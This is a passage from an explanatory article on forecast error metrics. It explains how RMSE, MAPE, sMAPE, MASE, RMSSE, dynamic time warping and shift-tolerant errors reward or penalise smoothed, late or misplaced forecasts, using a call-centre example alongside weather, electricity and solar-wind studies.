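Both versions predicted the positions of the tropical cyclones of June to September 2022 about equally accurately. Smoothing made the storms too weak in the original model's forecasts, increasingly so at longer lead times, while the retrained model kept their strength close to that in the weather data it was trained on.

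The effect on RMSE is less clear because Subich and colleagues report it for averages of nine forecasts started 12 hours apart, not for single forecasts. The RMSE of these averages changed little overall. The retrained model was somewhat worse at short lead times and began to do better at long ones. But averaging smooths the forecasts, which would hide most of any increase in RMSE caused by sharpness.

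Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues (2025), in *FastNet*, fill this gap by applying the same kind of loss to a model from Britain's Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute and scoring single forecasts. The RMSE rose by only a few percent, while the fine detail improved a great deal. In forecasts of Hurricane Ian, the version trained on squared error had peak winds that were much too weak. The retrained version did better from about five days ahead, but it tended to overestimate winds in extreme events. The small change in RMSE makes sense because most of the variance in the atmosphere is in large weather systems, so small features barely affect the metric.

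### Rankings that favour smooth forecasts

Sharpness raised the error only slightly in that experiment, but smoothing can still determine which model scores best. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (Decancq, Mortier and colleagues, 2026) compared six machine-learning models on temperatures 10 to 15 days ahead. Only FuXi and ArchesWeather had a lower average RMSE than climatology, the normal temperature for the place and date. FuXi had the lowest, 8% below climatology's, but over most of the globe its forecasts varied 25–75% less over time than real temperatures did.

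FuXi uses separate models for days 0–5, 5–10 and 10–15, and its forecasts lost fine detail sharply between day 10 and day 11, when the last model takes over. That model had apparently learned to reduce its long-range error by smoothing more. ArchesWeather's forecast averaged four versions of the model, which also smooths it.

The ranking changed during extreme heat in the affected regions. FuXi's RMSE was 30% higher there than globally, and ArchesWeather's was about 40% higher. AIFS, the European weather centre's model, had almost the same RMSE as it did globally and ranked first. It also had the most realistic variability of the six models, although its developers trained it on squared error too. The loss alone evidently doesn't determine how smooth a model's forecasts are.

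*Learning to Advect* (Pereira, Gaudreault and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal across lead times. For the pressure pattern about 5 km up, a standard test, the paper's model, PARADIS, had an RMSE about 10% lower than those of FuXi and another model, Baguan, after one day. After ten days, the RMSEs of FuXi and Baguan were about 15% lower than that of PARADIS. The paper also measures forecast activity, which is how much a forecast varies around normal conditions. FuXi and Baguan lost a lot of activity after about day five, while PARADIS stayed much closer to reality. The developers of PARADIS, who include Subich, have an obvious interest in attributing the reversal to this loss, but Decancq and colleagues independently found the same loss in FuXi.

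One way to find out how much of a lead is due to smoothing is to smooth each forecast by the amount that minimises its RMSE. *GraphCast* (2022) did this at each lead time for the model it introduced and for HRES, the European centre's physics-based model. The smoothing narrowed the gap between the models but rarely changed which one was ahead. In the help-line example, the equivalent is to compare $\sigma_y\sqrt{1 - r^2}$ for each forecast, which ranks them by correlation alone.

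Another check is to also score the forecasts with the adjusted loss of Subich and colleagues. *ThousandWorlds* (2026), a benchmark for models that imitate climate simulations of distant planets, did so and got almost the same ranking as with RMSE. The adjusted scores were 9% to 14% higher for every method, so no method benefited much more than the others from RMSE's bias towards smooth forecasts. That bias changes a ranking only when the competitors differ in how smooth their forecasts are, as FuXi and PARADIS do at ten days.

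### When damping is correct

If the user wants the expected value, a smooth forecast is the right one, and a sharper forecast is a worse estimate. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, say that the trade-off is "not necessarily a defect", because smoothing is part of why these models predict large-scale weather so well and stay stable over many days. Forecasters damped their predictions long before machine learning. *Probabilistic forecasting of temperature* explains that even the average of an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, is not the best estimate of the expected temperature, although it is already smooth. Shrinking it further towards the normal temperature, by an amount fitted to past data, gives a better estimate.

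Some decisions depend on the expected value. Suppose the help line pays more for calls at certain hours and wants to know its average bill over a year. If the rush starts at hour 3, 4 or 5 equally often, the mean forecast for each hour gives the right answer, while a sharp forecast of a rush at hour 4 every day gives the wrong one. *WeatherBench 2* (2023) similarly notes that good forecasts of average conditions are enough for some uses, but the smooth models it tested were poor at predicting the right category of rainfall and the strength of cyclones.

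The mean forecast is only partly useful to the manager who staffs for the peak. It spreads about 100 calls over hours 3 to 5, which correctly suggests that the rush could come in any of them. But it peaks at 37 calls, and staffing for 37 would leave the manager short-staffed on every possible day. No single forecast can show both the likely size of the rush and the uncertainty about its hour, so this manager needs a set of possible days, or separate forecasts of the peak's size and timing.

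Damping is also correct only to the extent that the forecaster is uncertain, and past forecasts can show whether it has gone too far. A straight line fitted to many days of hourly data, predicting the actual values from the forecasts, has slope $r\sigma_y/\sigma_f$, which is 1 when the damping is right for squared error. A slope below 1 means that the forecasts vary too much, and a slope above 1 that they vary too little. On the example day, Late's slope is 0.125 and Damped's is 2. If Damped's forecaster kept getting slopes near 2, doubling the forecast's ups and downs would lower the RMSE.

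## Exact timing in percentages: sMAPE

To compare exact timing across series of different sizes, evaluators often use the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which expresses each hour's error as a percentage of that hour's actual value and then averages the percentages:

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum \frac{\left|f_t - y_t\right|}{\left|y_t\right|}$$

Late is off by 86%, 133% and 200% in the three hours it gets wrong. WAPE weights those percentages by the number of calls, but MAPE counts every hour equally, so Late's MAPE is 419%/8, or 52%.

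Dividing by each hour's actual value produces very large percentage errors when that value is small. Early forecasts 70 calls for hour 1, when 10 came in. That 600% error makes up almost two thirds of its total percentage error for the day. Early's MAPE is 119%, which is worse than the 100% that a forecast of zero calls all day would get. For an hour with no calls, the percentage error is undefined. *Revisiting Day-ahead Electricity Price* (2024) describes the same problem in power markets, where hours with prices near zero dominate the MAPE regardless of the size of the actual errors.

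Percentage errors understate misses at peaks. Damped is 30 calls short in the busiest hour, an error of only 43%, while Flat's 10 extra calls in a quiet hour are an error of 100%. Hewamalage and colleagues warn against MAPE for seasonal series for this reason. They add that percentages only make sense on a scale with a meaningful zero. A forecast of 22°C on a day that reaches 20°C is 10% off, but in Fahrenheit it is 5% off.

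### How sMAPE works

The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) divides each error by the average of the forecast and the actual value, instead of by the actual value alone. In hour 4, Late forecasts 10 calls and 70 come in. The error is 60, the average of 10 and 70 is 40, and 60/40 is 150%. Doing this for every hour and averaging gives

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum \frac{200\left|f_t - y_t\right|}{\left|y_t\right| + \left|f_t\right|}$$

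The 200 is the 100 that makes a percentage multiplied by the 2 that comes from averaging the absolute actual and forecast values. No hour can score more than 200%, so one bad hour can't dominate the result as it can with MAPE.

| | MAPE | sMAPE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 88.1% | 68.9% | 20 |
| Late | 52.4% | 41.3% | 26.5 |
| Damped | 9.5% | 11.8% | 11.2 |
| Early | 119.0% | 62.5% | 31.6 |

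Flat has a better RMSE than Late and Early but the worst sMAPE of the four forecasts because of its errors in the quiet hours. In each of the six quiet hours, Flat forecasts 20 calls when the actual number is 10. The error of 10 is two thirds of the average of those two numbers, which gives a percentage error of 66.7%. Together, these hours make up 73% of Flat's sMAPE but only 19% of its squared error. Late is exactly right in five of the eight hours and Early in four.

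The double penalty still applies, however. A forecast of 10 calls in every hour, with no rush, has an sMAPE of 31%, which is better than Late's. sMAPE also penalizes missing a very large peak only slightly more than missing a smaller one. Forecasting 10 calls when 70 come in scores 150%, and forecasting 10 when 700 come in scores 194%.

Ng and colleagues found a similar reversal in real data. In their Twitter data on China's projects in East Africa, ARIMA had a much lower RMSE than the shifted baseline (431 against 732), but the shifted baseline had the lower sMAPE (54% against 60%).

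But a flat line doesn't always do badly on sMAPE. *Benchmarking Pre-Trained Time Series Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* (Hornek, Sartipi et al., 2025) forecasts the next day's hourly prices in five European markets. Among its three baselines, repeating the last known price for all 24 hours gave the best sMAPE, while copying each hour's price from the previous day gave the best MAE and RMSE. Prices near zero are a likely reason. If an hour's price was 2 euros yesterday and is 60 today, copying yesterday's price scores 187%, while a flat forecast of 80 euros scores 29%.

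### Volume or exact timing?

Ng and colleagues label sMAPE as a measure of both volume and exact timing, but exact timing fits better. Late and Early have exactly the right total but score 41% and 63%. Damped scores 12%, although its total is 25% too low. The forecast of 10 calls in every hour misses half the day's calls and still scores better than Late. Choosing a budget forecast by sMAPE would therefore mean choosing Damped, the only one of the four with the wrong total.

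### One name, several formulas

Some papers leave out the factor of 2, so the scale ends at 100% instead of 200% and Late scores 20.6% instead of 41.3%. Even among papers on electricity prices, *Revisiting Day-ahead Electricity Price* uses the 200% version and Hornek and colleagues use the 100% version, so a score of 20% in the second corresponds to 40% in the first. Hornek and colleagues also describe their metric as dividing by the average of the two values, but their formula divides by the sum. Anyone who programmed the metric from the description would get scores twice as high as the formula gives.

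Other sources use a scale from 0 to 2. The documentation for the *SMAPE* function in PerMetrics, a software library, lists both this version and the 200% one. A score of "0.4" could therefore mean 40% or 0.4%, depending on the scale, so a paper that reports sMAPE should include the formula.

The versions differ by more than a constant when values can be negative, as electricity prices sometimes are. The statistician Rob Hyndman traces their history in *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on R-bloggers. J. Scott Armstrong proposed an "adjusted MAPE" in 1985 that divided by the plain sum of the forecast and the actual value. Benito Flores halved this measure in 1986, which produced the 100% scale. Spyros Makridakis introduced the name "symmetric MAPE" in 1993 and used the absolute value of the sum. The formula above adds the absolute values of the forecast and the actual value.

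Suppose the actual price is −30 and the forecast is 10. The score is −400% with Armstrong's formula, 400% with Makridakis's, and 200% with the formula above. Armstrong gave the range as 0 to 200%, but as the R-bloggers post points out, neither his version nor Makridakis's has an upper limit when the actual and forecast values can sum to nearly zero. *Time series model selection with a meta-learning approach* (2019) still prints Makridakis's version. Taking the absolute values separately keeps the score between 0 and 200%, but any forecast with the wrong sign scores exactly 200%, whether it misses by 2 euros or by 200.

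### The asymmetry of the symmetric MAPE

sMAPE is symmetric only in the same sense as S-APE, so a forecast that is too low scores worse than one that is too high by the same amount. These are the scores when the actual value is 100:

| Forecast | MAPE | sMAPE |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 150 | 50% | 40% |
| 200 | 100% | 66.7% |

The error is 50 in the first two rows, but the higher forecast has a larger denominator and so a lower sMAPE. Goodwin and Lawton (1999) pointed out this asymmetry in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric mean absolute percentage error*, but the name still misleads people. For example, the survey *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) lists equal treatment of over- and underestimates of the same size as a property of sMAPE.

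The asymmetry can change which model an evaluator picks. With an actual value of 100, a forecast of 130 scores 26.1% and a forecast of 75 scores 28.6%, so the forecast with the larger error gets the better score. *A Framework for Evaluating Epidemic Forecasts* (2017) describes sMAPE as significantly biased toward large forecasts. Hewamalage and colleagues note that this may suit users for whom an underestimate is worse than an overestimate. The help line's manager could be one of them, but the formula fixes the size of the bias, which would match the manager's needs only by coincidence.

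### Zeros and low-activity series

When the actual value is zero, the error and the sum in the denominator both equal the forecast. The score is therefore 200% for any nonzero forecast, whether it is 1 call or 500. *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error: Unnecessary or Dangerous* (Kolassa, 2026) lists this among the metric's shortcomings for products that sell rarely. If the forecast is also zero, the formula gives 0/0, and the evaluator has to decide how to score it.

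That decision can reverse the ranking of two forecasts. Suppose a small help line gets four calls in 24 hours, each in a different hour. One forecast is zero calls in every hour. The other is one sixth of a call in every hour, which adds up to the correct total of four.

| | 0/0 counts as 0% | Hours with 0/0 left out | Modified sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero calls every hour | 33% | 200% | 30% |
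| 1/6 call every hour | 190% | 190% | 68% |

The last column uses a variant that keeps the denominator from getting too small by adding 0.1 to the sum of the two values and raising the result to 0.6 if it is lower. *Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction* (2026) uses an adjusted denominator of this kind because its two data sets have values near zero. The adjustment gives a small miss in an empty hour a lower error than a large one. Hewamalage and colleagues object to the 0.6 minimum for the same reason they object to a minimum denominator in WAPE, and add that nobody has worked out the variant's statistical properties.

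MAPE has a similar problem. *Hopformer* (2026), which introduces a forecasting model, computes MAPE only for steps where the actual value isn't zero. This avoids dividing by zero, but errors in empty hours then don't affect the score. For the small help line, a forecast of one call in every hour would have a MAPE of 0% but a total six times too high.

Many of the YouTube series that Ng and colleagues forecast are this quiet. The busiest of their five Corridor topics on YouTube had 410 videos and comments in 66 days, so at least 74% of the hours had none. ARIMA had the best sMAPE on 12 of the 15 YouTube topics, which Ng and colleagues attribute to the other baselines often predicting too much activity. But in an empty hour, how far a forecast over-predicts doesn't affect its score. For the quietest topics, ARIMA's advantage must therefore have come either from predicting exact zeros or from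 the minority of hours with some activity.

### How the wrong forecaster can win

Percentage errors can reward bad forecasting even when no value is exactly zero. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) shows this with a simulation. Each day's value $y_t$ is the square of a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma_t^2 = 0.05 + 0.75\sigma_{t-1}^2 + 0.2y_{t-1}$, so large values tend to cluster. The values average about 1 in the long run, with many small values and occasional large ones. The simulation compares three forecasters over 100,000 days. The statistician knows the process and the current variance, and forecasts $\sigma_t^2$, the true mean for that day. The optimist always forecasts 5, and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05. The table gives their average scores. The percentage errors are ratios, so 1.00 means 100%, and the relative error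 divides by the forecast instead of the actual value.

| | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Best forecast for each metric | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The statistician does best only on squared error. The pessimist does best on absolute error and absolute percentage error, and the optimist does best on relative error, although neither uses the data.

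This is because each metric has a different target, and the statistician always forecast the mean. The target for absolute error is the median, which here is only $0.455\,\sigma_t^2$. The statistician's forecasts were more than twice that, so the pessimist won narrowly.

The percentage errors are enormous because a few days have values very close to zero. On those days the error is roughly the forecast divided by the actual value, so the average score is nearly proportional to the forecast. The optimist's forecast is 100 times the pessimist's, so its score is also about 100 times as high. The best strategy is to forecast as close to zero as possible. Gneiting's forecast of 0.0000000001 scored 1.00, or 100%.

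Relative error has the opposite bias. For a constant forecast, it equals the absolute error divided by the forecast, which is 4.35/5 = 0.87 for the optimist and 0.96/0.05 = 19.2 for the pessimist. The forecast that minimizes relative error is $2.366\,\sigma_t^2$, well above the mean.

Gneiting shows that, in general, the forecast that minimizes the expected percentage error is the median of the forecast distribution after weighting each outcome by one over its value. Suppose an hour at the help line will have either 10 or 70 calls. The outcome of 10 gets seven times the weight of the outcome of 70, so a forecaster judged on MAPE should forecast 10 unless the chance of 70 is above 87.5%. With relative error, 70 gets seven times the weight of 10, so the forecast should be 70 once its chance is above 12.5%. With sMAPE, which has both the forecast and the actual value in the denominator, the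 forecast should be 70 once its chance is above 50%, as with MAE.

These results matter because businesses widely use percentage errors. Gneiting cites a 2007 survey in which 44% of respondents used them and 9% used squared error. He recommends telling forecasters in advance which metric or target to aim for.

### The forecasting competitions and scaled errors

The M competitions, a series of large forecasting contests, did a lot to spread these metrics. The first, in 1982, used MAPE as its main measure. M3, in 2000, used sMAPE, along with several others. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, published in 2006, recommended against every measure from both contests. Many existing measures came out infinite or undefined on its three ordinary example series, which included Disney's monthly stock returns and sales of a lubricant, and only MASE, which the paper proposed, worked on all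 three.

MASE scales the forecast's MAE by a naive method's past errors. If the past has $T$ steps, numbered by $s$, then

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{s=m+1}^{T}\left|y_s - y_{s-m}\right|} \qquad \text{RMSSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{MSE}}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{s=2}^{T}(y_s - y_{s-1})^2}}$$

Here $m$ is 1 for the plain naive method, or the length of the season for the seasonal one. RMSSE, the root mean squared scaled error, applies the same scaling to squared errors. The M4 competition combined MASE and sMAPE into one score, and M5 used RMSSE.

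Suppose that every past day at the help line had a rush of 70 and then 30 calls, at varying times, and 10 calls in each of the other hours. The number of calls changed by 60, 40 and 20 around each rush, a total of 120 over eight hours, or an average of 15 an hour. The average squared change was 700.

| | MASE | RMSSE |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Late | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Damped | 0.33 | 0.42 |
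| Early | 1.33 | 1.20 |

Late scores exactly 1 on both MASE and RMSSE because it matches a naive forecast that predicts each hour from the hour before. For a single series, MASE ranks forecasts exactly as MAE does, and RMSSE ranks them as RMSE does, because the denominator is the same for every forecast. The scaling can change the ranking only when an evaluator averages over several series. Unlike sMAPE, both metrics treat an error of 10 calls the same whether the hour is quiet or busy and whether the forecast is too high or too low.

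MASE keeps MAE's target, the median, and RMSSE keeps RMSE's target, the mean, which matters for series with many zeros. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) tested models of very different sizes on daily rainfall. About 73% of the days were dry, so the median forecast was usually zero. The 46-million-parameter model had a MASE of 0.6398, the same as a forecast of no rain at all. The larger models had exactly the same MASE as the 20-million-parameter model on at least 97% of the test windows. Hewamalage and colleagues prefer RMSSE for such series because the mean is above zero.

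### Where scaled errors fail

If a series never changed in the past, the naive method made no errors and the denominator of MASE is zero. Nearly constant series are more dangerous because MASE can still be calculated. In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) compared thirteen forecasting methods on data that included 47 Danish electricity series. One series was the hydroelectric output of an area with essentially no hydro power. Every value was zero except a single reading of 0.000001, so the denominator was about one billionth. Two neural networks forecast tiny positive amounts and got scores of 400 million and 60 million, which pushed their average MASE over all 47 series into the millions. Removing this series did not change their ranks.

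Moghadasi and Ghaderi now leave out any series with fewer than three distinct past values. *Hopformer* treats MASE as undefined when the denominator is zero, a rule that wouldn't have applied to the Danish series. *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator, which prevents division by zero but not necessarily absurd scores. Adding 0.00000001 for the Danish series would have left the worse network with a score of about 36 million. *A Trainable Reconciliation Method for Hierarchical Time-Series* (2021) suggests adding 1 to the denominator when training a model on MASE. This is reasonable for a series that counts calls, but for one that stays between 0 and 1, the added 1 would outweigh the original denominator.

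MASE can also mislead when the denominator is a normal size, because the denominator is calculated from past data and the errors come from the forecast period. A MASE above 1 therefore doesn't always mean that a method did worse than the naive forecast over the same period, though people often read it that way. On daily exchange rates, all thirteen methods that Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested scored between 2.39 and 3.23 over a 14-day horizon. The seasonal naive forecast itself scored 2.41, because its errors over those 14 days were 2.4 times as large as its usual past errors. Most of the methods were about as good as this baseline, even though they scored well above 1.

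Dividing a model's MASE by the baseline's MASE for the same period solves this. For one series, the past errors cancel out, leaving the ratio of the two MAEs. *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) does this with the seasonal naive forecast as the baseline, on tasks from GIFT-Eval, a benchmark with MASE as a principal metric. A value below 1 then means that the model beat the baseline. But the paper calls this ratio "MASE" too, so its scores aren't comparable with those of Moghadasi and Ghaderi.

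## Approximate timing: dynamic time warping and metrics that allow a shift

RMSE and MAE penalise Late twice for forecasting the rush one hour late. That is too harsh for a manager who can keep extra staff on for an hour either side of the forecast peak. Some metrics penalise small timing errors less because they also compare each forecast value with actual values at nearby steps. The best known is dynamic time warping (DTW), which comes from speech recognition.

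People say the same word at slightly different speeds each time, and they stretch some parts of it more than others. Sakoe and Chiba (1978), in *Dynamic Programming Algorithm Optimization for Spoken Word Recognition*, compared a recording with stored examples by stretching both in time until they matched as closely as possible, then measuring the remaining difference. The same method can compare a forecast with the actual values.

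### How DTW works

DTW pairs the values of the two series under three rules. The first values of the two series are paired with each other, and so are the last. The pairs never go backwards in time. Every value has at least one partner and may have several, provided they are consecutive. The DTW score is the smallest sum of within-pair differences that any allowed pairing can reach.

Two eight-hour days allow 48,639 different pairings, so trying them all is wasteful. The algorithm fills in a grid of 64 cells instead. The cell $D(i,j)$ holds the lowest cost of pairing the first $i$ actual values with the first $j$ forecast values:

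$$D(i,j) = \left|y_i - f_j\right| + \min\{D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1),\; D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

The formula works because the last pair is always $(i,j)$, and the pair before it must be one of the three neighbouring cells. The algorithm starts at $D(1,1)$, the difference between the first values of the two series, and fills in the grid row by row. The final cell, $D(n,n)$, is the score.

This is the middle of the grid for Late, with the best path in bold:

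| | Late, hour 3 (10) | Late, hour 4 (10) | Late, hour 5 (70) | Late, hour 6 (30) | Late, hour 7 (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual, hour 3 (10) | **0** | **0** | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| Actual, hour 4 (70) | 60 | 60 | **0** | 40 | 100 |
| Actual, hour 5 (30) | 80 | 80 | 40 | **0** | 20 |
| Actual, hour 6 (10) | 80 | 80 | 100 | 20 | **0** |

The cell for hour 4 of both series compares 70 calls with 10. The difference is 60 and the smallest neighbour is 0, so the cell is 60. One cell to the right compares the actual peak with the forecast peak. The difference is 0 and the diagonal neighbour is 0, so the cell is 0. The path leaves the grid's diagonal when it pairs Late's extra quiet hour with the actual hour 3, and returns to it at the end of the day. Late's score is 0, the same as a perfect forecast.

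| | Sum of absolute errors | DTW |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 120 | 120 |
| Late | 120 | 0 |
| Damped | 40 | 40 |
| Early | 160 | 140 |
| 10 calls every hour | 80 | 80 |

DTW can't exceed the sum of absolute errors, because pairing each hour with the same hour is always allowed. The two are equal for a constant forecast, since stretching it doesn't change its values. Only forecasts that vary over time can therefore score lower on DTW than on the sum of absolute errors.

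Dynamic time warping reduces Early's error only a little because it has to match the first hours of the two series with each other, and likewise the last hours. Rabiner, Rosenberg and Levinson (1978), in *Considerations in Dynamic Time Warping Algorithms for Discrete Word Recognition*, note that the original method assumes the two recordings start and finish in exact synchrony. Early's 70 calls in hour 1 must therefore be matched with the 10 actual calls in hour 1, which adds 60 to its error. If both series began with one more hour of 10 calls, Early would score 0.

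### Which forecasts DTW rewards

The forecaster in the earlier example knows that the rush will be 70 calls and then 30, starting at hour 3, 4 or 5 with equal probability. Forecasting the mean of each hour minimised expected squared error, and forecasting the median minimised expected absolute error. A forecast of 70 calls at hour 4 and 30 at hour 5 has a DTW distance of 0 whichever hour the rush starts, compared with 40 for the hourly medians and 66.7 for the hourly means.

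So DTW doesn't reward forecasters for damping the rush when they're unsure of the hour. A forecaster who knows what the rush looks like should forecast it at full size, even with only a rough idea of when it will come. This suits someone who wants a realistic simulated day, but not someone who needs the average number of calls in each hour.

### Versions and formulas

The recurrence above counts each pair once. *Dynamic Programming Variations in Automatic Speech Recognition* attributes this version to White and Neely. Sakoe and Chiba's own version counts the difference twice after a diagonal step and divides the final cell by the combined length of the two series. Under their version, the four forecasts score 0 (Late), 5 (Damped), 12.5 (Flat) and 13.75 (Early). The ranking is the same as in the table, but the scores aren't comparable.

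The 2022 preprint by Ng and colleagues gives the standard recurrence but defines the DTW score as the sum of $D(i,j)$ over the whole grid, and the 2023 journal version has the same formula. Most cells belong to bad pairings that the best path avoids, so their sum means little. For the help line, a perfect forecast would score 3,360 and Late 3,300, so Late would rank above the perfect forecast.

This is probably a mistake in the notation, not the calculation. The published scores lie between 0.40 and 0.92, although typical hourly errors on the busiest data set were above 20,000 posts. With errors that large, the final cell of the 168 by 168 grid would be far above 1, and the sum over all the cells would be much larger still. Ng and colleagues must have rescaled the series or the scores, but the formula doesn't include that step.

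Rescaling can change the ranking. A common method is to subtract each series' own mean and divide by its own standard deviation. Damped has the same ups and downs as the actual day at half the size, so rescaling makes the two series identical. Damped then scores 0 and ties with Late, even though Damped's peak was 30 calls too low. Flat has no score because its standard deviation is zero. If the size of the peak matters, it is better to leave the series in calls or divide both by the same number.

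### What a score of zero can hide

DTW does not penalize lateness itself. If the rush in the Late forecast always came an hour late, the forecast would score 0 every day, even though such a regular error would be easy to correct.

DTW can also ignore extra calls. Suppose a forecast has 70 calls an hour for three hours starting at hour 4, then 30 calls in the next hour and 10 in each of the other four. DTW can match all three busy hours to the one real peak, so the forecast scores 0, even though it totals 280 calls and the actual total is 160. The staffing manager would pay for a three-hour peak when the real one lasts one hour, and the budget would be 75% too high.

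Sakoe and Chiba proposed two limits on the stretching. A window allows two values to be paired only if they are at most $r$ steps apart. They set $r$ to cover about a tenth of a second of speech. A slope constraint limits how many steps in a row can repeat the same value. They reasoned that too much freedom makes different words look alike. It also makes bad forecasts look good. With a slope constraint that requires a diagonal step after every repeat, the forecast with a three-hour peak no longer scores 0. The forecast with a two-hour peak, which totals 220 calls, still scores 0.

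With a one-hour window, Late still scores 0, because its rush is only an hour late. Early scores 160 with a window of one or two hours and 140 with a window of three hours or more. A DTW score therefore needs to be reported with its window, just as a volume error needs to be reported with its period.

### Solar wind: a constant against a physical model

The solar wind is a stream of charged particles from the Sun, and faster streams within it sometimes reach the Earth. In *The Dynamic Time Warping as a Means to Assess Solar Wind*, Samara, Laperre and colleagues (2021) tested EUHFORIA, a physics-based simulation, against wind speeds measured by a satellite. They split the time from November 2017 to September 2019 into 22 periods of 18 to 48 days.

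For each period, they divided EUHFORIA's error by the error of a constant forecast equal to the average observed speed. The constant forecast had the lower MSE in 16 of the 22 periods, but the lower DTW score in only 5. In all 11 periods where the metrics disagreed, EUHFORIA did better on DTW. In December 2017, for example, its MSE was 74% higher than the constant's, but its DTW score was 30% lower. The plots show that EUHFORIA predicted fast streams like the observed ones, but later, so MSE penalised it twice for each stream, once when the observed stream arrived and once when the predicted one did.

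The constant forecast is an unusually strong baseline here because it uses the average speed of the period being forecast, which no real forecaster would know in advance. However, stretching can improve EUHFORIA's score but not the constant's. Samara and colleagues' DTW also sums absolute differences, while MSE squares them, so part of the disagreement between the two metrics may come from the squaring and not the timing. Including MAE would have separated the two effects.

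A second comparison used a baseline with a realistic shape, the wind speeds from 27 days earlier, which is about one rotation of the Sun. This baseline beat EUHFORIA in 16 periods on MSE and in 19 on DTW. The two metrics disagreed in only 3 periods, and this time DTW was less favorable to EUHFORIA. Most of the disagreement in the first comparison therefore came from using a flat line as the baseline.

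Before computing a score, Samara and colleagues also smoothed the observations over 12 hours, because DTW otherwise tries to match small fluctuations that the model doesn't produce. They moved the boundaries between periods so that no fast stream was cut in half. The end points also affect the score. In one test, they compared a month of observations with the same data shifted by a day. The score was 0 when they filled the gaps at the ends with constant values and 5,243 when they filled the gap with the real data from the day before. The higher score is still only 2% of the constant forecast's score for the month.

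Their window was two days either way, because the fast streams in EUHFORIA's forecasts arrived up to about two days early or late. This is a weak way to set a tolerance, because a worse model would get a wider window. In the period when EUHFORIA had its best DTW score, some of the paired points were a full two days apart. An operator who has to protect a satellite on a particular day might not call that a good forecast.

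DTW gives a best path as well as a score. Samara and colleagues used this path to list the differences in time and speed between each pair of matched points. These differences distinguish a forecast that is a day late from one that is 60 km/s too slow, which a single score can't do.

### Reordering the forecast: household electricity

Household electricity use has sharp peaks at irregular times. Haben, Ward and colleagues (2014), in *A new error measure for forecasts of household-level, high resolution electrical energy*, decided against DTW for two reasons. DTW preserves the order of events, but a household may do the laundry before cooking one day and after it the next. DTW also adds little or no error for repeated peaks, as in the three-hour rush above.

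Their alternative, the adjusted error, reorders the forecast. Each forecast value may move by up to $w$ steps, and each must fill exactly one place. The adjusted error is the lowest error that any such reordering can reach:

$$E^w = \min_{P}\left(\sum_t \left|f_{P(t)} - y_t\right|^p\right)^{1/p} \qquad \text{with } \left|P(t) - t\right| \le w$$

Here $P(t)$ is the original position of the forecast value that ends up at step $t$. With $w = 0$ and $p = 1$, this is the ordinary sum of absolute errors. Haben and colleagues used $p = 4$ so that a missed peak counts far more than many small errors. Finding the best reordering is the same problem as assigning workers to jobs at the lowest cost, which a standard algorithm called the Hungarian method solves.

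For the help line, with $p = 1$:

| | No shift | $w = 1$ | $w = 2$ | $w = 3$ | DTW, no window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Late | 120 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Damped | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Early | 160 | 160 | 120 | 0 | 140 |

Early scores 0 at $w = 3$, because the adjusted error has no rule about end points. Reordering a forecast doesn't change its total, so with $p = 1$ the adjusted error is never smaller than the error in the total. The forecast with the three-hour peak therefore scores at least 120 at any $w$.

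Late needs $w = 2$ to reach 0, although its rush is only one hour late. Moving the two busy hours one hour earlier means moving the quiet hour before them two hours later. In general, $w$ must be at least the delay or the length of the rush, whichever is longer.

Haben and colleagues illustrate the metric with an invented day of 20 time steps that has one peak. The flat forecast has an error of 0.82. A "reasonable" forecast, which has the right peak slightly misplaced, has a higher error of 0.99 because of the double penalty. Allowing shifts lowers the reasonable forecast's error to 0.79 at $w = 1$, 0.48 at $w = 2$ and 0.20 at $w = 3$. At $w = 3$ its error equals that of the "good" forecast, and the two differ only in the average distance their values had to move, which is 0.6 steps for the reasonable forecast and 0 for the good one. A fourth forecast, with the peak in entirely the wrong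 place, has an error of 1.00 with or without these shifts.

They then tested three forecasting methods on ten weeks of half-hourly smart-meter data from British homes, forecasting each day of the last week. The first method was a flat line at the previous week's average. The second repeated the same day of the previous week. The third, which they called averaged adjustment, combined several past weeks after lining up their peaks. They expected the methods to rank in that order, from worst to best.

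For three example households, the ordinary error didn't give that order. The flat line came first in two of the three homes, and repeating last week beat the averaged forecast in the third. With shifts of up to an hour and a half ($w = 3$), the averaged forecast came first in all three. The results for 600 homes compare each method with the flat line:

| | Better than flat without shifts | Better only with shifts | Not better |
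|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat last week | 105 | 270 | 225 |
| Averaged adjustment | 360 | 208 | 32 |

This is good evidence that the ordinary error can make useful forecasts look poor, but weaker evidence that the adjusted error identifies the right one. Haben and colleagues judged the metric partly by whether it agreed with a ranking they already had in mind. The averaged forecast also had an advantage, because its method lines up past weeks by minimising the same adjusted error. Reordering never lowers the flat line's error, so a larger $w$ can only move homes out of the last column.

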